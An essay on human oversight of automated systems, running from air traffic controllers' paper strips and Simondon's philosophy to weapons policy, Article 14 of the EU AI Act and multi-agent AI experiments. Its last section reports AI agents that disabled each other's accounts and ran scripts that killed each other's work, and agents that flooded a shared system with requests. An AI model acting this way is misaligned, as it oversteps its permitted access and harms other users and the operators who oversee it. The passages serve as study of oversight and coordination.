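Mackay found that much of the strips' value lay in handling them. Taking a new strip from the printer and finding a place for it made the controller register the flight. Controllers put the strips of two conflicting aircraft side by side, or pushed one out of line as a reminder. A controller taking over a desk usually touched every strip and moved some of them. Mackay concluded that rearranging the strips was more important than their final layout. The software engineers, by contrast, thought the strips mattered because of the information on them, and some designers saw no functional difference between writing on a strip and choosing from a menu with a mouse.

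The strips also helped controllers manage each other's attention. If a new flight could wait, the planning controller kept its strip on her side of the desk. If the flight needed attention soon, she moved the strip to the edge of the radar controller's view. For an urgent problem, she put the strip right in front of him, sometimes leaning across, but he could still finish what he was doing before he looked. This practice meets Klein and colleagues' requirement about attention because the planning controller can see how busy her colleague is and place the card strip accordingly.

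Some of these habits bear on the problems Bainbridge described. The controllers checked every aircraft in turn, first on the radar and then on the strips, whether they had one aircraft or two dozen. Several distrusted software that would do this for them at busy times, because they feared the quiet times would become so boring that they would stop paying attention. A few senior controllers deliberately made the traffic more complex than necessary to stay ready for emergencies, which Mackay notes may have added risk at the time. A relief controller could start directing traffic within about a minute, while the previous one stayed nearby for another five minutes. Bainbridge's plant operators, by comparison, came in 15 to 30 minutes early. The jobs are too different for a strict comparison, but the annotated strips save the relief controller from building a complete picture from memory.

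At Maastricht, Mackay's host told her that controllers had switched to electronic strips. Over two days, the only person she saw use them was a student taking a test. The controllers explained that the strips arranged themselves automatically, "making them useless". They all kept a pad of paper for notes. One said she didn't always reread hers, but writing helped her remember what she had decided.

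Maastricht also shows that the value of strips depends on the traffic. Aircraft there stayed in a sector for two to five minutes, so controllers could mostly react to the radar. In Paris, aircraft stayed for 25 minutes or more on average and routes crossed at many more points, so controllers had to plan.

Field observation can show how people use a tool but not how many accidents it prevents. Mackay acknowledges that the factors behind the controllers' safety record were largely unmeasured. They would also have been hard to measure because accidents were so rare. Paper also had risks. One student put a strip in his pocket during a busy spell and then couldn't find it. Mackay proposed keeping the paper and making it the interface to the computer, so that controllers could continue writing on and moving the strips while the computer read them.

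### A Simondonian reading of the strips

Guchet, who had taken part in a 2002 study of French control rooms for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, thinks Simondon would probably have defended the paper strips. Simondon wanted working groups to organize themselves around the operation of their machines and not around rank or personal influence. Guchet uses the strips to correct the misunderstanding that this view would have put him on the side of the managers who wanted electronic ones.

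A flight is one continuous movement, but controllers divide the sky into sectors and handle the flight in pieces. In Guchet's account, the strip connects these pieces by carrying each controller's instructions to the next, so that controllers in separate sectors can manage the same flight together. The strip is therefore the technical object around which the group has organized itself. Guchet calls it a support for the "transindividual", Simondon's term for a bond between people that goes deeper than their social roles and that technical objects can carry.

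Guchet also applies Simondon's margin of indeterminacy, the part of an operation that outside information can still settle. Controllers could write what they needed on a strip and put it where they liked. Software that fixed these choices beforehand might look more advanced but leave the group less able to coordinate. He concludes that automation can reduce coordination in a system, as Simondon's low opinion of automatism would suggest.

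Mackay treats the strip mainly as a good tool, and lists what it does for memory, attention and teamwork. Guchet sees that it also holds the group together, which helps explain why controllers defended it so strongly. If the strip was how they formed a team, they had reason to fear that replacing it, even with a better tool, would break up the team. Mackay cites the sociologist Sophie Poirot-Delpech, later Guchet's co-author on the Eurocontrol study, for the view that strips were part of a controller's identity, but does little to develop the idea.

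Mackay's observations count against Guchet's claim that strips pass from hand to hand as a flight moves between sectors in the same room. She found this in airport towers, but en-route centres such as Athis-Mons normally printed a new strip for each desk. Controllers there carried strips across the room only when they split a group of sectors between desks or merged them again. So the continuity Guchet describes must also have depended a good deal on telephone calls and the computer.

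The margin of indeterminacy also fits the strip less well than he suggests. Simondon used the term for machines, and a piece of card doesn't respond to anything, though the people around it do. The computer couldn't read what controllers wrote on the strip, so when one agreed a new altitude and recorded it only on paper, the conflict-detection software went on using the old one. Paper therefore kept the controllers open to one another but left the machine partly closed. A follower of Simondon could fairly argue for replacing it, provided that the new system opened the machine and kept the controllers open to one another. Mackay's computer-readable paper was an attempt to do this.

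### What replaced the strips

The French air navigation service, DSNA, chose to remove the strips altogether. Its new system, 4-FLIGHT, shows flight information on screens, and controllers enter their instructions into the computer. According to DSNA's *Modernisation technique du système français de navigation aérienne* (2022), the system continually updates each aircraft's predicted path and warns a controller who enters an instruction that would create a conflict. The machine is more open in Simondon's sense, because it takes in decisions that used to exist only on paper.

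DSNA and the company Thales launched the programme in 2011. DSNA says they designed it to keep the human as the central decision-maker, and controllers helped test it from 2012. About twenty controllers from the Paris centre took part in six rounds of trials in 2016. In June 2022, Reims became the first centre to use it officially.

The centre at Athis-Mons followed more than 25 years after Mackay's study. DSNA's *Rapport d'activité 2024* describes simulator training for about 330 controllers there. The centre had tried 4-FLIGHT on real traffic several times since 2023. It switched over for an operational evaluation on 5 November 2024, and the authorities asked airlines to cut departures from Paris by 5% for the changeover. The centre went back to the old system over Christmas to restore normal capacity. It officially adopted 4-FLIGHT on 11 February 2025, temporarily losing about 10% of its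 capacity. Dekker and Woods would have expected disruption like this, because the controllers were learning a different way to work as well as a new tool.

Mackay wrote that attempts to change these practices radically would almost certainly miss hidden safety factors and were likely to create dangerous, perhaps fatal, situations. DSNA's figures don't support this prediction. In 2024 its controllers handled a record 3.4 million flights, with two large centres already working without strips. One of these, at Aix-en-Provence, lost all its radar displays for nearly five minutes that March, the sort of failure that made the controllers Mackay studied value paper. DSNA found no resulting danger to any flight. But an operator's annual report is limited evidence and can't replace another four months of observation in the control room. It doesn't show whether controllers still check every aircraft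 in quiet periods, or how a planning controller now gets a busy colleague's attention.

Some of 4-FLIGHT's functions seem meant to serve the same purpose as the strips. Controllers can group related flights on the screen, share an agenda and negotiate with each other through the system. Guchet asks whether these functions hold a team together as the strips did, and only a study of the teams could answer that.

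DSNA took a different approach at Orly's control tower. It bought an electronic strip system already in use in Dublin, and says that staff had to adapt their working methods to the tool, "and not the reverse". This approach gives DSNA regular updates from the manufacturer. The title of Faverge, Leplat and Guiguet's 1958 book describes the opposite, adapting the machine to people.

DSNA and its German counterpart are now studying a digital assistant in a project called DIALOG. To be useful, the assistant would have to anticipate what a controller intends to do. The project is also developing ways to measure workload and attention as the controller works. At Athis-Mons in the 1990s, the planning controller judged the same things by watching her colleague's hands and listening to his calls before deciding where to put the strip.

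## What law and policy mean by meaningful human oversight

Lawmakers who want human oversight share ergonomists' aim of having people and machines work well together, but they also have to protect the people affected, such as a job applicant rejected by software or a family living near a military target. Ergonomists mostly leave that protection to others.

The best case for human oversight holds even if machines are more accurate than people. An AI system that judged loan applications better on average than any bank officer would still be wrong about some applicants. They would need a person who could understand what happened, correct it, stop the system if it was making the same mistake with others, and answer for the result. A program can print an explanation, but it can't pay compensation, lose its job or stand trial. A better machine would make fewer mistakes, but the people it misjudged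 would still need someone to do these things, so this argument, unlike an entry on Fitts's list, doesn't become outdated as machines improve.

A bank can answer for its loans as a company without an officer looking at each one, but correcting or stopping a decision takes somebody close to it who has the time and the power to act. Rules often expect one reviewer to answer for decisions, correct them and stop them.

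### Control over weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British group that works on arms law, proposed it in 2013, and governments took it up at United Nations talks in Geneva the following year. The group argued that hardly anyone accepts a machine using force with no human control at all, and that a soldier who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him to, with no idea what he is firing at, doesn't control the weapon in any sense that matters. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude that soldier's kind of control, but it is less clear what the word includes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested in law.

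The United States instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. American diplomats told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the policy doesn't require anyone to control the weapon by hand. A commander can exercise judgement hours before the weapon strikes, when deciding where, when and against what to release it.

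The directive therefore permits weapons that select their own targets, and controls them mostly through procedure. Senior officials must review such a weapon before formal development and again before it is fielded. Some weapons are exempt from review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The department must also test weapons under realistic conditions and give trained operators an interface that is easy to understand. These rules are more specific than the campaigners' phrase, but they regulate the decision to use a weapon more than what happens afterwards, so a weapon released on sound judgment may still be impossible to recall.

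In November 2026 the United States and China briefly appeared to have settled on a common rule, but the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it in more than one way. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover every choice of target, while the second would let a person order the operation to begin and leave all the targets to machines.

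The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains neither version. In it, Xi says that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but he doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Xi's general remark is compatible with Bessent's account, but together they don't establish a common rule.

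The two governments had been more definite before. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision and includes no means of checking it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel gives them a way to contact each other when something goes wrong, but no rule about who decides.

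### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to supply the definition that diplomats left open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from an idea in the debate on free will called guidance control. Roughly, a person controls an action if it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons, so that they would have acted differently given a good enough reason to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to machines and derive two necessary conditions:

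- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the environment it works in.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, who can appreciate both what the system is capable of and their own responsibility for what it does.

Neither condition requires a human in the loop. An airbag deploys in milliseconds without human approval, but it responds to the reason its designers had for building it, and engineers who understand it can answer for what it does. On this account, an airbag is under meaningful human control, while the soldier with the button may not have such control.

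A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how the conditions work. An Uber test car was driving itself at night with one operator at the wheel when it hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, and a car braking hard from that speed can stop in roughly three seconds. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It had no way to classify someone away from a crossing as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had also made the software wait a second before any emergency braking, to avoid stopping for false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software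 drove. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone.

The car failed the tracking condition because it didn't respond to a person in its path, though everyone involved had a reason not to hit people. It did respond to another of Uber's reasons, avoiding needless stops. Simondon would have called the car open, since information from its sensors continually changed what it did. The tracking condition also requires that the information change the right things for the right reasons.

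Tracing is less clear. The operator knew she had to take over, but there is little evidence that she knew the software could not recognize a pedestrian there. The engineers could have known that, but it is uncertain whether any of them considered themselves responsible for a death on the road. The condition requires the same person to understand both the software's limits and their own responsibility. If a manager had known about this limit and approved the car for use anyway, the outcome would have been traceable to that manager, but the car would still have hit the pedestrian.

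The example also shows that the account doesn't settle whose reasons count when people's reasons conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio address this problem in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* for cars that switch between human and automatic driving, such as Teslas with Autopilot. They sort reasons and agents by how they relate to what the car does, from a driver's immediate intention to wider plans and social aims. Policymakers still have to choose which ones the car must respond to, but the classification makes that choice explicit.

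### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. *Article 14* sets out this requirement in five paragraphs (European Commission, consolidated text of 27 July 2026).

Paragraph 1 of Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider (the company that develops the system) either builds these measures into the system or identifies them for the deployer (the organization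 that uses it).

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies the list to a recruiter who uses software that ranks applicants.

| Point | The overseer can | The recruiter, for example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that it has seen few foreign degrees, and notices when it ranks everyone who has one near the bottom |
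| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Knows that she may be inclined to accept the ranking |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Doesn't read a score of 80 as an 80% chance of doing well in the job |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Interviews someone it ranked low |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Suspends it, and the applications wait in a queue instead of going to the reject pile |

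Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate, and this exemption covers many of the cases where a false match would do the most damage.

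Point (b) is unusual because it names a psychological finding, automation bias, in law. But it only requires the provider to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticize the Act's uneven division of responsibility for the bias between providers and deployers, and doubt that its focus on providers deals adequately with design and context as causes. For instance, the recruiter's employer sets her pace. If she has to check 200 applications an hour, she has 18 seconds for each, and a warning from the software company won't give her more time. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but it sets no minimum time for review.

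The Act leaves such details to technical standards. Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024), in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, consider that the Act defines human oversight in much more detail than earlier EU law, which required oversight without defining it, but they are concerned about who writes the standards. A company that follows a harmonized European standard is presumed to comply with the law. Private bodies draft these standards by consensus among interested parties and have usually charged for access to them. How long a reviewer needs to judge a person's application is partly a technical matter, but it also affects that person's rights, and EU case law reserves essential political choices for the legislature.

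Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the final regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before the original deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

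- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education, migration, biometrics and access to essential services.
- **2 August 2028** for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Some recruiters may therefore use exempt software for years.

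### Reviewers who cannot do the job

Ben Green criticizes such rules most directly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies worldwide. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded from the experimental evidence that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people who estimated defendants' risk with an algorithm's help did worse than the algorithm alone. They couldn't judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own, and they used its advice in ways that raised their risk estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

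Green argues that ineffective review does harm. A government that promises a human check can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have had to defend, and the vendor can shift responsibility to the official who made the final decision. He wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit their case to public review. He thinks agencies that can't do this shouldn't use the algorithm.

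His evidence is mainly about accuracy, but a law may require a person for some other reason. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, three American law professors, argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that laws rarely specify the reason, and they distinguish nine roles. A person may be there to correct errors, to keep the system going or shut it down in an emergency, to give reasons that make a decision legitimate, to protect the dignity of those affected, or to bear liability. A person may also stand in for human values that people are reluctant to hand over, slow the process down, preserve a job, or help users deal with the system.

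These roles need different people and conditions. A recruiter who corrects errors needs data on the software's mistakes and time to look for them. A recruiter who protects applicants' dignity needs time to talk to them, and might do that well without improving any decisions. A recruiter whose job is to slow the process down does it badly if she is efficient. A law that requires only a human in the loop lets the employer choose the cheapest role. Crootof and colleagues also warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the nickname for Fitts's list, in which lawmakers assume that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. Adding a person may instead combine their weaknesses, and it creates a new system that the law then has to regulate.

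At its worst, the role of bearing liability makes a person what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the person nearest an automated system similarly takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the state of the reactor, cut back its emergency cooling, and received much of the early blame.

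The Tempe crash followed a similar course. The safety board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because she was watching a show at the wheel, but Uber had given her a task that, based on vigilance research, she could be expected to do badly.

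The crash also shows that a rule requiring every outcome to be traced to a person is easy to satisfy by putting somebody in the seat. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven guard against this by requiring, as part of their tracing condition, that the person can appreciate what the system does. If a court or company drops that requirement, the person becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they may not understand.

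### Conditions for effective oversight

Defenders of oversight accept much of this and conclude that the job needs a proper specification. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer is effective only with all of the following:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can change what the system does, or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer can find out enough about the system and the situation.
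- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide and act on the decision, without fatigue or pressure getting in the way.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer means to do what the role is for.

The operator in Tempe had causal power, because she had a brake pedal and a steering wheel. But she had poor access to what the software was getting wrong, and hours of uneventful driving had weakened her self-control. Her intentions hardly fit the job while she was watching a show. Examining the job this way before the test drives would have revealed the problems with access and self-control, which Uber, not the operator, was in a position to fix.

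Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person has to spot bad outputs while the AI keeps running normally. In synergy, the person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, so that ideally the two together perform better than either would alone.

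A little arithmetic shows why leaving the good outputs alone matters. Suppose the AI gets a fraction *e* of yes-or-no decisions wrong. The reviewer catches a fraction *c* of those errors, but also overturns a fraction *f* of the correct decisions. The final error rate is

*e* · (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) · *f*

and review reduces errors only if *e* · *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) · *f*. Take 10,000 loan decisions, of which the AI gets 2%, or 200, wrong. A reviewer who catches half of them prevents 100 errors. If she also overturns 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions, she adds 196, and the bank ends up with 296 errors instead of 200. To do any good she would have to overturn barely 1% of the correct ones. As the AI improves, that allowance shrinks. The sum treats all errors as equal, though, whereas Gaube and colleagues count severity as well as likelihood.

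Gaube and colleagues' framework also divides the work among several people. In their example, software flags possible bleeding in brain scans and a radiologist reads the scans. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, a safety officer watches for declines in the software's performance, and compliance officers can demand retraining. This division answers the complaint that no single reviewer could do everything the law expects. It doesn't address all of Crootof and colleagues' points, because a definition based on harm leaves little room for a person whose role is to give an applicant a hearing. Gaube and colleagues also concede that nobody yet fully understands under what conditions oversight works.

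Regulators still need a way to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether overseers make a difference. A checklist can confirm that the recruiter has an override button and has read the warning about bias. Measuring *c* and *f* would require a trial with known errors among the applications, which Article 14 doesn't expressly require. Without such trials, Green's objection still applies, because an agency can comply on paper while using a human check that makes its decisions worse.

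### Human-factors findings in the rules

European lawmakers took more than the idea of automation bias from human-factors research. Article 14 also reflects the findings that overseers need displays they can interpret and that the right kind of oversight depends on how autonomous a machine is. It refers to stopping a system "in a safe state" because switching a machine off can itself be dangerous. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires clear feedback on a weapon's status and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

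Article 14 leaves out several inconvenient findings from human-factors research. It sets no limit on how long a person may monitor a system that rarely fails, though vigilance declines within half an hour. It doesn't require overseers to practice the task by hand regularly, so a deployer can appoint a competent overseer and let that person's skills fade. It relies on overseers being aware of automation bias, which neither training nor instructions prevent, according to the 2010 review. Teams show the bias too, so a second person may not catch a false biometric match, although separate verification should help if neither person knows what the other decided. Standards could still fill some of these gaps before December 2027.

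However, standards that cover one product at a time would not address how several systems interact. All four systems in the railway control room could meet every requirement of Article 14, including stop buttons, and the controller would still have no way to tell them about the ferry.

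## Is a human coordinator always needed, or only until machines improve?

A railway could now try giving its controller's job to an AI agent. On the evening of the ferry, the agent could look up the sailing times, write the code that passes them to the route-setting system and send a message to the ferry company. Whether the railway would still need a controller depends on why it needed one before. Simondon holds that the need is permanent, because machines cannot do what an organizer does. Under function allocation, the railway needs her only until a machine coordinates better than she does. The legal reason for having a person is that somebody must answer for the result and put it right, which holds however good the machine is.

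Simondon's position depends most on what machines cannot do, so AI challenges it most. Some of his premises have held up much better than others.

### Open machines and their conflicts

Simondon thought that closed machines have fewer possible uses, and that machines can form an ensemble only if outside information can change what they do. AI agents meet this condition well. The same language model can take in a timetable, an error message or a passenger's complaint, and agents built on it can respond to each other's work. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Working without active human intervention, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. Carlini concentrated on the tests and working arrangements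 that would keep the agents on track.

Simondon's argument also requires that open machines keep running into conflicts that their separate designs don't settle. He never showed that they do, but AI agents now provide examples. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

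### An organizer that was an AI agent

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested what it takes to settle such conflicts by comparing single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to no more than $1,000 a patient.

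No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people. Even a program that treated nobody else would cost, per patient,

(27 · $4,000 + 73 · $500) / 100 = $1,445

In each team, one agent acted as project manager and divided the program among eight coders. The teams mostly caught fewer cases than the single agents. The teams' share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, but only 5 points lower or less with two weaker models. On another task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a more capable model doesn't reliably make a safer team.

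Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, so they discovered its failures less often, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. Across the models, single agents had a 24-point advantage on the sepsis task, which fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues took account of whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker for the recommender, but it fits what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a human group leaves a problem to the others.

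Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have an AI project manager write a safety specification for the whole system and make one AI coder responsible for the system's safety, with permission to change any file. People were involved only beforehand, when the researchers wrote the instructions that created these roles.

The teams needed an organizer concerned with the whole, as Simondon claimed, but the organizer was a machine. The study also counts against his view that no single machine can replace an ensemble, because one agent writing the entire program did about as well as the best-organized team, at least on a task small enough for one agent.

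The conflict between the two goals also resembles what Simondon called a problem. Nobody told the agents how to rank safety against cost, so they had no fixed measure of success to use in their calculations. Simondon could answer that both goals came from people, and that the single agents' preference for safety came from the company that trained them.

### From one researcher to none

The human share of coordination can shrink quickly in projects to check mathematical proofs by computer. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalizing the proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

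In August 2026, dozens of AI agents working under one researcher, Tianyi Peng, took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic describes Peng's mathematical input as occasional high-level instructions, such as to finish one important theorem soon.

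The agents did some of the organizing themselves. They usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones this way. When one agent estimated that a lemma would take days, another found that the lemma depended on a theorem the project had estimated would take months. In such cases the agents changed how the parts of the project fitted together, a task Simondon had reserved for people.

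However, the agents had failed in earlier attempts because they lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had built with three others, according to his laboratory at Columbia University (DAPLab, 2026). The laboratory describes the platform's central idea as a unified tree of mathematical statements, which let agents see which pieces were ready to work on. People had therefore made the agents' work compatible before the run began, by designing the platform.

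By November the agents could work without Prove2Me or a researcher. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and four colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, that proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. They claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database, and their proof was one-seventh as long as the earlier one.

In November, people still supplied a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the route, the definitions, 47 lemmas from the August proof, and the division into lead and helpers. The agents also ran on a newer model. The two runs are therefore not a fair test of which arrangement is faster. But Peng steered the agents in August and nobody did in November, which is roughly what function allocation would predict.

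A larger project kept more people involved. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The project had to resolve 34 noteworthy faults or gaps in the published record. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 contributors and explains that people gave the agents their initial blueprint. This shows how one company staffed the work, but fewer people might have been enough.

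Formal proof is also an unusually easy field for machines to coordinate in, because Lean accepts or rejects each piece, so every agent can check whether its work fits. A railway has no such check on whether one group of passengers should wait for another. Anthropic's experiments included a task closer to the railway case, in which swarms of agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game for people to play. In one version, an agent acted as chief executive and assigned the work, but this made little difference. All the games were bad, with inscrutable displays and a pace unsuited to human players, and Anthropic concluded that the models still needed significant human direction. Apparently none of the agents, including the chief executive, could tell whether a person would enjoy the game.

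### Ideas that came from machines

Fermat's theorem already had a proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a grant to formalize it, thought we learned nothing about mathematics from the August result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. A harder test of Simondon's view is whether machines can find ideas that nobody gave them.

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable that joins all the stations on a railway. Computer scientists had spent decades looking for a method that finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. The researchers credited the main ideas entirely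 to an AI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. They had verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

On the day the paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of Valiant's conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture is that one of two similar-looking algebraic formulas takes far more additions and multiplications to compute than the other.

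In these cases people moved from having the ideas to checking and explaining them, and machines have begun to take over those jobs too. Lean can do the checking, and an AI can explain another machine's output to human readers. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the morning after OpenAI released 372 results, when people appeared to have understood hardly any of the proofs. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the problems. She found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help, and asked Astra to piece together claims scattered through it.

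These results are hard to reconcile with Simondon's view that a machine's structure determines in advance what kind of information it can acquire. In Simondon's defense, a language model's learned parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so its basic rules don't change during the operation. But the model still found methods that its makers had not given it.

Simondon's inference from how a machine is built to what it can do looks unsafe for another reason. In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), Aaronson notes that nobody had to build self-reference into language models, yet they can discuss themselves better than most people can. However, Simondon said that a machine could never question its own aims, which is different from discussing itself.

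Simondon's distinction between training, which narrows behaviour, and learning, which broadens it, is easier to test. AI shows signs of both. General-purpose models can work in a wide range of environments, from proving theorems to writing compilers. But when 30 of Anthropic's agents started on the game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. Agents asked to write short stories on no particular subject repeatedly produced the same title.

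### Simondon's best reply

Simondon could accept all these results and still say that the agents only arranged means towards ends that people had given them. Even an original proof of a stated theorem answers a question that people had already asked. In texts from 1953 that Alombert reprints, Simondon accepted that a machine can replace a person in a definite function by working differently. His example was a calculating machine in Paris that used binary numbers, which people would find exhausting. If arranging trains to meet a fixed goal is a definite function, a machine can do it. Simondon then needs to defend only the claim that a human must do the rest of the coordinator's job, which is deciding what the ensemble is for.

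The reply cannot be refuted if every new aim counts as a means to an earlier one. Suppose an AI coordinator holds back two trains so that passengers can catch the ferry. A defender could say that it was only following a general instruction to serve passengers, but the human controller had the same instruction. By that standard, she too only answered a question and did not solve a problem.

A fair test of whether a coordinator can change its ends has to hold people and machines to the same standard. The experimenter would first write down the coordinator's ends, then supply information that conflicts with them. To pass, the coordinator would have to adopt a different end, give up the old one where the two conflict, and later apply the new one in situations unlike the one that prompted it. Simondon would call this a conversion if a person did it. If he refused to call it a conversion when a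 machine did it, he would no longer be making a claim about what machines can do.

One of Anthropic's experiments comes fairly close. Three agents on the same server each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down each other's work. For each of two older models, most of the 120 runs ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with a newer model, Mythos 5, ended in a truce. In successful cases, the agents recognized that their instructions conflicted, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to intervene.

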